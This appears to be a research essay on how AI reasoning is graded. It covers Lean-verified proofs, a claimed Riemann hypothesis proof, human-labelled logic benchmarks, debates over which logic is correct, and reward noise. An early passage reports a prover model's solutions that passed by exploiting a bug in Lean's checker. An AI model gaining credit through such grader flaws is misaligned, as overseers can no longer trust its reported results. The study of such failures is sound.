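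Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper proves a real result, but not the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena Project, Lean code accompanied 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases it didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

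Faults in the checking software can also let models get credit for invalid proofs. A bug in older versions of Lean let a tactic report success without a valid proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed solutions relied on it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

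### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a conventional paper. The code had 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to referee by reading.

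The result was settled within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct after four checks:

1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

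Mathlib's statement is that every complex number *s* has real part 1/2 if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the excluded values should be −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there, so the last condition ensures that the invented value can't affect the result.

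The communities' statement links to the detailed results in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The axiom check lists only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so the proof meets the usual standard for Mathlib and contains no hidden assumption or unfinished step.

AI systems had found several bugs in Lean's kernel earlier in the year, so the checkers also needed scrutiny. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one response, a checker called con-leche that Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Con-leche accepted the full Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. An older version had returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the proof's definitions, and Sutherland recorded this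 separately from a rejection.

An intuitionist could still object to the use of `Classical.choice`, but the double-negation translation narrows the disagreement. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation gives the same answer for every whole number. Intuitionists agree that each calculation either gives that answer or doesn't, because anyone can carry it out, so they accept the step from not-not-*P* to *P* for each one. An intuitionist who accepted the translated versions of the proof's other assumptions would therefore have to accept the claim about whole numbers.

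## Human judgement as the correctness standard

A proof assistant applies written rules. Other graders use answer keys based on what people accept, drawn either from annotators' judgements or from experts' reports of how people reason. This method is appealing for inferences stated in English, because speakers' judgements are the main evidence for what words like "all", "if" and "must" mean.

### From "all" to "some"

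In 1983, the psychologists Stephen Newstead and Richard Griggs asked people to judge arguments such as "All M are K, so some M are K", where the letters stood for classes. They found that 73% judged this one valid. Replacing the letters with nouns such as "artist" and "beekeeper" made no significant difference.

A clear majority seems to favor the traditional reading, but the figure doesn't show why the other 27% objected. A modern logician would object that there may be no M. Someone who assumes that M has members might still object that "some M are K" suggests that some M are not K. The second objection explains why people disagree about whether "Some elephants are mammals" is true, since nobody doubts that elephants exist.

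*« At least one » problem with « some » formal reasoning paradigms* describes experiments that separated the effect of wording from that of reasoning. Some participants saw the ordinary quantifiers, and others saw versions that spelled out the logical meaning, such as "at least one and possibly all" for "some". With the clarified wording, people gave significantly more of the answers that formal logic counts as correct, and fewer that relied on reading "some" as "some but not all". Clarified premises had the same effect on syllogisms. Roberts, Newstead and Griggs (2001), in *Quantifier interpretation and syllogistic reasoning*, had earlier noted that people clearly misread premises in simple tasks, but that this was much harder to show in full syllogisms.

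Part of the apparent disagreement about logic is therefore a disagreement about what "some" means, and a question-writer can fix that. But the clarified wording doesn't settle existential import. Nothing about the letter M suggests that the class might be empty, and a modern logician who assumed that it had members would accept the inference too. To find out which reading people prefer, an experimenter would have to ask about a class that might be empty.

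### What a majority label hides

Suppose a dataset builder asks five people about M and K and records the majority verdict. If 73% of the population accepts the inference, the label will be "valid" about 87% of the time. With 101 people it will be "valid" almost every time, but 27% of the population will still reject the inference. Adding annotators makes the label more stable and measures the disagreement more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement.

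Adding annotators helps when disagreement is noise, as when someone misreads a question. But in 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that people often disagree systematically in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context. A grader could reward a model for matching the spread of human answers, but not with an answer key that records only the most common label for each question.

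Majority voting can also produce a key that no consistent person would accept. Imagine three annotators, one who uses the traditional reading, one who uses the modern reading, and one who takes "some S are P" to mean "some S, if there are any, are P":

| Claim | Traditional | Modern | "If there are any" | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All S are P" implies "some S are P" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
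| "Some S are P" implies that there is an S | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "All S are P" can be true when there are no S | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. The first is that "all S are P" implies "some S are P", the second is that "some S are P" implies there is an S, and the third is that "all S are P" can be true when there are no S. If "all S are P" is true when there are no S, the first two answers imply that there is an S. Adding equal numbers of annotators from each camp would produce the same contradictory answer key.

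### Disputed inferences with "if" and "must"

The textbook "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) report in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally consider this a poor account of the English word. For example, it would make "No student will fail if she studies hard" imply that every student will study hard.

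Even modus ponens, the rule that infers *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*, has an apparent counterexample, which the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1985. Holliday and colleagues give a basketball version, in which the Lakers, Warriors and Celtics are the only teams that can still win a tournament:

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
2. The Warriors won't win.
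3. So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

Suppose the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%. Line 1 is certain and line 2 is 75% likely. But the conclusion, that the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't, is only about 17% likely (5 in 30), because the Warriors are much stronger than the Celtics.

A defender of modus ponens can read "if" as textbooks do, so that line 3 means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win. That is 75% likely, so the example no longer counts against the rule, but few theorists accept this reading for English. A better defence is that someone who *knows* the Warriors won't win can safely infer line 3, since only two teams remain. On this view, modus ponens preserves certainty but not always high probability. The right answer key then depends on whether the premises are meant to be taken as certain or merely likely.

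"Must" causes a similar dispute:

1. Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden.
2. It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden.
3. So Fido is inside.

This looks like disjunctive syllogism, but an owner who knows only that Fido is in one place or the other could accept both premises without concluding that he is inside. One reply is that "must" changes its meaning, from "must, supposing that he isn't inside" in line 1 to "must, given what we know" in line 2. The argument would then be ambiguous, like the one about banks, and would not be a counterexample to the rule.

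Holliday and colleagues say that experts mostly agree about whether people are inclined to draw such conclusions. Experts still dispute whether these inferences are invalid or only seem so because the interpretation shifts. A human answer key can therefore be an uncontroversial record of what people accept, even while its use as a standard of validity remains contested.

### Language models and the experts' key

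Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models, the newest from 2024, on these and other patterns. For each pattern they wrote one example, used language models to help create 19 more, and added 20 with invented words such as "flugel". They based their answer key on claims in philosophy, logic and linguistics about which inferences people accept, and didn't survey people themselves. They sensibly left the disputed patterns out of the overall score. The best model scored 89.5% overall when answering directly.

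The models that did best on the undisputed patterns all accepted McGee's inference when they answered directly, and most still accepted it surprisingly often when they reasoned step by step. The prompts asked whether the conclusion had to be likely if the first premise was certain and the second was likely, the version of the question that most favours McGee.

A grader can detect some inconsistent answers without deciding who is right about "must". GPT-4 models accepted the Fido argument as written above, but rejected it when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden". They also accepted that "might not" implies "not must". Anyone who accepts that implication and the original argument has to accept the reworded one, so at least one of the three answers was wrong.

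In later work on "probably", *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models thousands of yes-or-no questions. Each model's score was the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the answer key had "yes" and the other on questions where it had "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a random guesser scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, although the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible.

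Some questions about valid inferences were worded "Is it not correct that…?" The answer in the key is "no", because the conclusion *is* correct. But English speakers often answer "yes" to such a question to agree with the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions worded with "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% on those worded with "not correct" or "not valid". Reversing the key for the second group would raise Sonnet's score on that group to 82.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's score would rise from 20.8% to 79.2%, close to the 78.1% it got with the other wording.

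Hasan and colleagues recognise the ambiguity but suggest that it confuses the models. These two models' scores fit better with the conversational reading of the questions. The main finding doesn't depend on this, since only ten models score above 0.5 when all negated questions are excluded.

The benchmark's formal definition also conflicts with ordinary usage. It counts "probably A" as true when A has a probability of at least 0.5, so "probably heads" and "probably tails" would both be true of a fair coin. That makes the inference "probably A, so not probably not-A" invalid, but the answer key marks it as valid. Requiring a probability *above* 0.5 would fix the definition and match how people talk about coins.

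*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) avoids relying on human judgements by stating the rules in each question. Logicians usually take "necessarily *p*" to mean that *p* is true in every accessible situation, and "possibly *p*" to mean that it is true in at least one. So "necessarily *p*, so possibly *p*" is valid only if there is always an accessible situation, just as the unicorn argument depends on there being unicorns.

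The main test used 160 pairs of questions with the same premises and conclusion but different rules, which changed the correct answer. Answering directly, DeepSeek V4 Flash got both questions right in 4.4% of pairs, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With reasoning on, it got both right in 88.1% of pairs. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules in a separate test, different models' answers fitted different standard logics best. A model may therefore be able to follow a convention that it wouldn't have chosen by default.

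### Permission and obligation

Standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of duties, has the same structure. An act is obligatory if people do it in every acceptable situation, and permitted if they do it in at least one. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on such inferences. Their key mostly follows the formal theory, but departs from it on three patterns where it conflicts with ordinary intuitions:

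| Inference | Standard deontic logic | Benchmark key |
|---|---|---|
| You may travel to Japan or France, so you may travel to Japan | Invalid | Valid |
| You may learn to sing, so you may learn to sing or dance | Valid | Invalid |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Invalid |

The first pattern is called *free choice* because the permission seems to let the listener choose. The third is called Ross's paradox. A defender of the standard logic can say that the paradox's conclusion is true but misleading, since it suggests that lying would satisfy the duty.

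A grader can't simply add free choice to the standard logic, because any single permission would then imply permission for everything. If the grader accepted the first two patterns together, "You may learn to sing" would imply "You may learn to sing or dance", which would imply "You may learn to dance".

Following intuition throughout causes a different problem, because intuitions can conflict with standard logic. From "You aren't allowed to travel to Japan or France", most speakers would infer "You aren't allowed to travel to Japan." By contraposition, which swaps premise and conclusion and negates both, "You're allowed to travel to Japan" would imply "You're allowed to travel to Japan or France." The benchmark rejects inferences of that form. To accept the first inference and reject the second, a grader would have to give up contraposition or hold that "or" works differently in prohibitions.

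GPT-4o agreed with the answer key on 40% of the Ross questions, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 10%. Both scored 100% after seeing one solved example of each pattern, including a version of Ross's paradox about posting or burning a letter. This shows that models can learn a convention quickly from an example, but it doesn't show that their original answers were logical errors.

The step from "must" to "may" was also difficult, although both the standard logic and the benchmark accept it. GPT-4o accepted it only 57% of the time, but always accepted the contrapositive step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues consider this inconsistent. However, one question goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health." GPT-4o rejected this inference because "can choose to" implies that the person is free not to, and many people would probably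 agree. Ozeki and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to how the questions express permission, so the problem is as much with the wording as with the models.

### Statements that seem neither true nor false

Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise such truth-value gaps, which resemble the ones Strawson proposed for statements about empty classes.

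Their human standard comes from earlier experiments. In one, Manuel Križ and Emmanuel Chemla found that adults often judged both kinds of sentence neither completely true nor completely false. In another, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences. The second result is weaker evidence for a gap, because someone who thinks both sentences are false would also reject them.

Nakshbandi and colleagues tested seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 scenarios with mixed groups. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither". All four prompts told them to act as strict logicians, and three added further instructions. The table shows how often, on average, a model gave the same answer to the positive and negative sentences:

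| Prompt | Both "neither" | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 5% | 38% |
| Explains that mixed groups make both sentences neither true nor false | 11% | 53% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Asks the model to check each member of the group | 14% | 32% |

The increase from 5% to 11% came from Yi-1.5, which went from 1% to 56% when it was given the rule. The average for the other six models fell to 3%. Llama 3.1 labelled both sentences false in 99% of scenarios after being told that they were neither true nor false.

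Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute the results to a bias towards two truth values. With the basic prompt, though, "false" is reasonable for both sentences if the first means all the patients improved and the second means none did. The instruction to be a strict logician may also have discouraged ordinary usage. Neither explanation applies when the prompt states the rule, so failures with that prompt are better evidence that these small models can't reliably use a third value.

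The key also leaves out part of the human behaviour it is meant to represent. The study acknowledges that people sometimes accept "The patients improved" when there are only a few exceptions. With the basic prompt, models accepted the positive sentence, which the key marks wrong, in 25% of scenarios where all but one member of the group had the property and in 9% where the group was about evenly split.

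### When people accept bad arguments

Human judgement is a sensible standard when the aim is to communicate. If a model's summary of a drug trial says "the patients improved", that should mean what readers would normally take it to mean. Similarly, when a waiter says "You may have soup or salad", the diner may choose either one, even though that conclusion doesn't follow in standard deontic logic.

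Acceptance works less well as a definition of validity. People, like language models, tend to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. If acceptance made arguments valid, the same form could be valid when the conclusion was about dogs and invalid when it was about unicorns. Its validity could also change when people learned something new about dogs.

People also make mistakes that don't depend on an unusual logic. In *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, Jönsson and Hampton (2006) discuss the principle that if every sofa has some property, so does every sofa of a particular kind. Yet people can accept a statement about all sofas and reject the same statement about all uncomfortable handmade sofas. Perhaps they take "all sofas" to mean typical sofas, and so haven't contradicted themselves. But if they mean every sofa without exception, they have made a mistake, no matter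 how many people make it.

A more careful human standard would use the judgements people reach after someone has clarified the wording and shown them possible counterexamples. This would remove many mistakes about sofas and much of the confusion over "some". It wouldn't settle existential import, which careful logicians still disagree about.

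## Whether there is one correct logic to grade by

Careful logicians still disagree about some inferences after clearing up the wording. Anyone who builds a grader for those inferences has to decide whether it may mark one side wrong. That depends partly on whether only one logic is correct.

### One correct logic

Logical monists hold that only one logic correctly describes what follows from what. Graham Priest calls this task the "canonical" application of logic. Monists can accept that other systems are useful for other purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* mentions the Lambek calculus, which models the grammar of phrases, and a monist can use it for that without treating it as an account of good argument. If monists are right, a grader that used the correct logic could mark a dissenting answer wrong just as it would an incorrect sum.

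Timothy Williamson defends classical logic. Steinberger (2019) notes in *Three ways in which logic might be normative* that Williamson and Gila Sher both take logic to describe the most general features of the world. Williamson thinks logicians should choose between systems as scientists choose between theories, by their strength, simplicity and fit with what people already know. Classical logic does well on this test because it is simple, proves more than its weaker rivals and underlies most of mathematics.

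Priest is a monist too, but defends a paraconsistent logic. One reason is the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Priest concludes that it is both. If so, explosion can lead from a true contradiction to a false conclusion, so it isn't valid. A grader built on Williamson's logic would accept the argument from two conflicting stock entries about lamps to a conclusion about chairs, but one built on Priest's would reject it. Monism allows a designer to call one of these verdicts an error, but it doesn't settle which one.

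Priest argues that a valid argument must preserve truth in every situation, whatever its kind. On this view, if several logics each describe some genuine situations, only the arguments that are valid in all of those logics are really valid. JC Beall and Greg Restall object that this could leave almost nothing, perhaps only the inference from a statement to itself. Priest replies that some rules hold because of what the logical words mean. For example, "*P* and *Q*" can't be true in any situation where *P* isn't.

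Logical nihilists accept the demand for complete generality and conclude that no form of argument meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sentence that is true as a premise and false as a conclusion, which would make even the inference from a statement to itself fail. "This sentence is a premise" seems to be such a sentence. Critics answer that "this sentence" refers to something different each time, so the example doesn't repeat one statement.

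Nihilists can still use ordinary arguments where such oddities don't arise. But if they are right, the correct label for every form in a logic test is "invalid", and a grader that used that label would give full marks to a model that rejected every form. A designer who wants the labels to be informative has to limit which situations count as counterexamples.

Choosing one logic doesn't settle existential import, because someone who thinks classical logic is the only correct logic still has to decide whether the English sentence "all unicorns are hairy" implies that there are unicorns.

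### Carnap's principle of tolerance

Rudolf Carnap rejected the search for one true logic in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). "In logic there are no morals", he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He held that anyone may build their own logic if they state its rules clearly. Carnap thought that the rules give the logical words their meaning, so someone who adopts unusual rules for "or" has chosen a different language rather than made a mistake about "or". People can choose between languages on practical grounds.

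Under this principle, a designer may grade by either the traditional or the modern answer key, as long as the question states the rules. The SemEval task page didn't meet this condition because it didn't mention existential import.

Stating the rules isn't enough to make a logic useful, though. In 1960, Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" that lets you infer "*A* tonk *B*" from *A*, and *B* from "*A* tonk *B*". So "lamps are in stock" gives "lamps are in stock tonk chairs are in stock", which gives "chairs are in stock". With these rules, any statement proves any other, even when the premises are consistent.

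Paul Boghossian raised a deeper objection. Snow was surely either white or not white before anyone gave a meaning to the sentence "Either snow is white or it isn't." If so, people didn't make that true by choosing rules. Carnap would have replied that logical sentences have no content and only help people reason with other sentences, but this view has lost much of its support.

A designer can reject Carnap's account of logical truth but keep his requirement to state the rules. A question that asks what follows under stated rules has a definite answer whichever logic is correct, so Priest and Williamson could mark it the same way.

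### Several correct logics

Beall and Restall think that more than one logic is correct. They argue that the definition of validity leaves open which kinds of situation count, and that the classical, intuitionistic and relevant choices are equally good ways to make the definition precise.

They accept a way of filling the gap only if the resulting logic is *necessary*, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion; *formal*, so that validity doesn't depend on the subject matter; and *normative*, so that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion has gone wrong.

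If logical pluralism is right, disjunctive syllogism is valid in one good sense and invalid in another. A question that asks only whether it is "valid" therefore has two defensible answers, and a grader with a single label will mark one of them wrong. The designer can avoid this by specifying which logic to use.

Pluralists can say that two schools of expert logicians are both right and still count some unusual answers as mistakes. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Many leave out the card showing an odd number, which is a mistake because a vowel on its back would break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if these people were just using "follows from" in a sense of their own, that wouldn't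 explain why they later judge their own answers wrong.

Monists can also accept that ordinary usage doesn't settle the definition of "valid". People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered what water is, and ordinary usage didn't rule out the theories that turned out to be wrong. "Valid" might work the same way, so two definitions could fit everything people say about validity and one of them could still be wrong.

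Pluralism helps less with existential import. If "all" has its modern meaning, the unicorn argument leads from a truth to a falsehood in the actual world, so a standard that approved it would fail the necessity requirement. Defenders of the traditional reading can reply that "all" means something different, but then the two sides are judging different arguments.

### Quine's objection

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that in many disputes about logic, the two sides are talking about different things. He argued that if someone seriously questions the basic laws of negation, the two sides have stopped talking about negation, and "neither party knows what he is talking about". On this view, the intuitionist who rejects "*P* or not-*P*" and the classical logician who accepts it are discussing two different principles that are written the same way.

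A grader that marked the intuitionist wrong would be like an American teacher who corrects a British pupil for calling the floor above street level the first floor. Both should translate the answer before marking it.

Some logicians reply that a logic can change while its words keep their meaning. Susan Haack's example comes from Gerhard Gentzen's system for classical logic, in which an argument can have several conclusions at once. Such an argument is valid if at least one of its conclusions must be true when the premises are. The system can prove excluded middle like this:

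1. *P* follows from *P*.
2. So, with no premises at all, at least one of *P* and not-*P* holds.
3. So "*P* or not-*P*" holds.

Line 2 has two conclusions, so the proof fails if a logician allows only one at a time. The rules for "or" and "not" stay the same, so it is hard to argue that either word has changed meaning.

Hartry Field compares logic with physics. J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford had such different theories of the electron that they may have meant different things by "electron", yet they still disagreed. Quine's objection is more convincing for existential import than for excluded middle, because both sides of the dispute over existential import agree once the question states whether there are any unicorns.

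Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply a related theory of meaning to language models. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a word's meaning depends on the inferences speakers treat as proper. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the human feedback used in training. If they are right, training with a traditional key might change a model's meaning for "all" without correcting any mistake. They acknowledge that the theory fits language models imperfectly and needs more evidence. Consensus is also an unreliable basis for an answer key, because a majority of annotators can endorse answers that contradict each other.

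### The collapse objection

The best-known objection to pluralism starts from a practical question about what to believe. Suppose Ann is either in the museum or at the concert, and a reliable source tells you she isn't in the museum. By disjunctive syllogism, she is at the concert. This argument is valid in classical logic but not in relevant logic, and a pluralist holds that both logics are correct. Should you believe that Ann is at the concert?

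Stephen Read argues that you should:

1. The premises are true.
2. Classical logic is correct, so its valid arguments never lead from truth to falsehood.
3. So Ann is at the concert.

Relevant logic gives you no reason to doubt line 3, because an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who followed only relevant logic would miss a truth that the classical logician gets. The stronger logic therefore seems to be the one to follow whenever the two differ, and pluralism collapses into monism. The result is less clear if each logic accepts some arguments that the other rejects. But Stei (2017) argues in *Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism* that a more general version of the objection threatens a family of pluralist views.

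Pluralists have several replies. One, defended by Colin Caret, is that "valid" changes its meaning with the context, much as "I" refers to different people depending on who is speaking. Both logicians can then speak truly, because the relevant and classical standards belong to different conversations. But someone who is trying to find Ann still seems to have good reason to choose the classical standard.

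Gillian Russell and Christopher Blake-Turner deny that logic itself determines what people ought to believe. In their view, a logic describes what follows from what, and any duty to believe the conclusion comes from elsewhere. Stei replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because Read's three lines are only about truth and so lead to the same conclusion even if logic imposes no duties.

Field offers a more modest pluralism. People choose a logic to serve their aims in forming beliefs, and those aims can compete. For example, a logic that lets people prove more may be less safe when information conflicts. Field thinks there is often no fact about which balance is best, although some choices can be worse than others.

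Another kind of pluralist matches each logic to a kind of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this version, which assumes that names without a bearer make sentences neither true nor false and that paradoxes make sentences both:

| The language contains | Statements can be | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No empty names or paradoxes | True or false | Classical |
| Empty names only | True, false or neither | Strong Kleene logic (K3) |
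| Paradoxes only | True, false or both | Logic of Paradox (LP) |
| Both | True, false, both or neither | First-degree entailment (FDE) |

This view avoids the collapse because it never assigns two logics to the same language. It is also the easiest version for a designer to use. First-degree entailment is the logic of Belnap's four values, so a grader could apply it to records that may conflict and use classical logic for records that someone has checked.

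Read's argument also depends on the premises being true. If one source reports that Ann is in the museum and another reports that she isn't, you can't assume line 1, and the classical logician loses the advantage. The collapse objection is therefore a good reason to use the stronger logic when the premises are reliable, but not when they conflict.

### Why validity doesn't settle what to believe

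Suppose you believe that Ann is at the concert, and that if she is there, her car is gone. These beliefs imply that the car is gone. Then you look outside and see the car. *Modus ponens* is still valid, but you should give up one of your beliefs instead of concluding that the car is gone.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, used this kind of case to separate logic from reasoning. Logic is about which statements imply others, while reasoning is a way of changing your beliefs, sometimes by dropping some. Harman also pointed out that the mind is finite. Your belief that the car is outside implies that either the car is outside or pigs can fly, but there is no point in adding that to your beliefs.

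Even a rule against inconsistent beliefs has exceptions. Suppose an author has checked each of the 300 claims in a book and is 99% sure of each one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. The author can reasonably believe every claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake, although these beliefs can't all be true. Philosophers call this the *preface paradox*, because authors often admit in a preface that errors remain.

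John MacFarlane proposed a systematic way to look for the link between logic and belief. A *bridge principle* starts with "If these premises entail this conclusion" and ends with a claim about what someone should believe. The principles vary in three ways:

- They can impose a duty, grant a permission or give a reason that other reasons may outweigh.
- They can concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it.
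- The duty, permission or reason can apply to the conclusion alone, to the whole combination of beliefs, or to the premises and the conclusion separately.

This gives 18 principles. The table compares four of them on Harman's problems:

| If the premises entail the conclusion, then | Lets you give up a premise instead | Avoids useless beliefs | Allows the author's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion | No | No | No |
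| You ought either to believe the conclusion or not to believe all the premises | Yes | No | No |
| You ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| You have a reason not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last principle has a weakness too. Someone who accepts two simple premises and denies their obvious conclusion seems to have made a definite mistake, not just ignored one reason among others. MacFarlane would keep a strict duty and accept that the author can't satisfy every duty at once.

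Field's answer uses degrees of confidence. If a conclusion follows from *n* premises, then:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ sum of the confidences in the premises − (*n* − 1)

If you are 90% sure of each of two premises, you should be at least 80% sure of the conclusion that follows from them, and if you are certain of both, you have to be certain of the conclusion. For the author's 300 claims, the formula gives a minimum of 297 − 299 = −2, which is no restriction, so the author can consistently doubt that they are all true.

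### Marking a verdict and marking a step

These problems don't affect a grader that asks whether the statement about Ann's car follows from the two beliefs. It does, even with the car in plain view. They do affect a process reward model or any other grader that marks steps of reasoning. Suppose a model's solution contains these lines:

1. Ann is at the concert.
2. If Ann is at the concert, her car is gone.
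3. Her car is outside.
4. So Ann isn't at the concert after all.

A grader that required the model to apply *modus ponens* to lines 1 and 2 would mark line 4 wrong, although line 4 may be the most sensible response. A test of classical validity would accept line 4, but because the first three lines conflict, it would also accept "Ann is at the concert" and "pigs can fly", so the test can't distinguish good revisions from bad ones.

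Whether the model may withdraw line 1 depends on the task. In a logic exercise, the premises are usually suppositions, and a model that drops one is answering a different question. In an investigation, the premises are evidence, and it may be a mistake not to drop one. So the designer has to specify both which logic to use and which statements the model may not withdraw.

A grader that rewarded only validity would give credit for "The car is outside or pigs can fly", which follows from line 3 but adds nothing to the solution. It would also penalise "The engine is cold, so nobody has driven the car in the last few minutes", which is reasonable but not valid.

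Steinberger distinguishes three uses of a standard that help explain what a mark means. An *evaluation* compares a belief or act with an ideal. A *directive* guides someone deciding what to think or do. An *appraisal* is a basis for praise or blame, so it must take into account what the person could reasonably have known. Suppose a mathematician accepts some axioms but denies a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The denial falls short of the ideal, but it would be unfair to blame the mathematician, and "believe everything that follows from your axioms" would be useless advice.

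Grading a final verdict is closest to evaluation, while rewarding each step works more like a directive, because developers use the reward to change how a model reasons. An ideal that nobody can always meet may be acceptable for evaluation but still be poor guidance.

### Whether someone can adopt a rule by being told it

Even after a designer has chosen a logic and stated its rules, a reasoner has to be able to use them. Lewis Carroll raised this difficulty in 1895 with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion that follows. Achilles gets it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise still refuses, and it refuses again after each premise Achilles adds. As Harman says, to get from premises to a conclusion, you also need to be ready to draw it.

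In the 1970s, Saul Kripke used a similar idea to question whether people can choose their logic. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, later named this the *adoption problem*. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, retell Kripke's example. Someone believes that all ravens are black, but can't see that this implies anything about a particular raven in a box. You explain that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the person believes you. To use this principle, they have to reason as follows:

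1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "All ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

But the step to line 3 applies a general statement to a particular case, which the person can't do. Padró concludes that nobody can adopt such a basic rule. People who already reason by it don't need to adopt it, and accepting it isn't enough to make anyone else start. The same difficulty seems to arise for *modus ponens*. Kripke took the problem to show that, in an important sense, logic can't be revised, but Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, disputes how much follows from it.

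Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill. Just as people can't learn to ride a bicycle only by believing a description of it, they may need practice with a coach before they can use a new rule. Defenders of the adoption problem can accept this, because they deny only that accepting a rule is enough to be able to use it. Devitt and Roberts reply, in effect, that a change in someone's reasoning can be rational even if it comes about through practice.

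Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that no significant revision of logic faces the problem. Anyone who speaks a language can already put particular words into a general pattern and reason with "if". These abilities are enough to apply a new rule, so the person in Kripke's example is unlike anyone who would actually choose between logics.

This reply is convincing for the rules graders disagree about. The adoption problem concerns adding rules, so it doesn't arise when a classical reasoner gives up explosion or excluded middle. Moving from the modern reading to the traditional one does add a rule, the step from "all S are P" to "some S are P". But to apply it to unicorns, a reasoner only has to recognise that "all unicorns are hairy" fits the pattern and conclude that some unicorns are hairy. Andrieu and Sileo's experiment with "necessarily" and "possibly" suggests that some language models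 can do this, since DeepSeek V4 Flash usually followed the rules in the question when it reasoned before answering.

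## What training does with a disputed answer key, and ways to grade

Some language models can follow an unfamiliar logical rule when the question states it, but many training questions don't state which convention applies. The model then has to infer it from the rewards. What it learns depends on how many of the disputed labels follow each convention and how the grader turns those labels into scores.

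### Error rates depend on the intended standard

Researchers usually describe an unreliable grader by comparing the reward it gives with the reward its designer intended. In the model that Gupta and Joshi set out, the intended reward *r\** is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. One number combines them:

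*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*J* is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose rewards carry no information, and −1 for one that always rewards the wrong answer.

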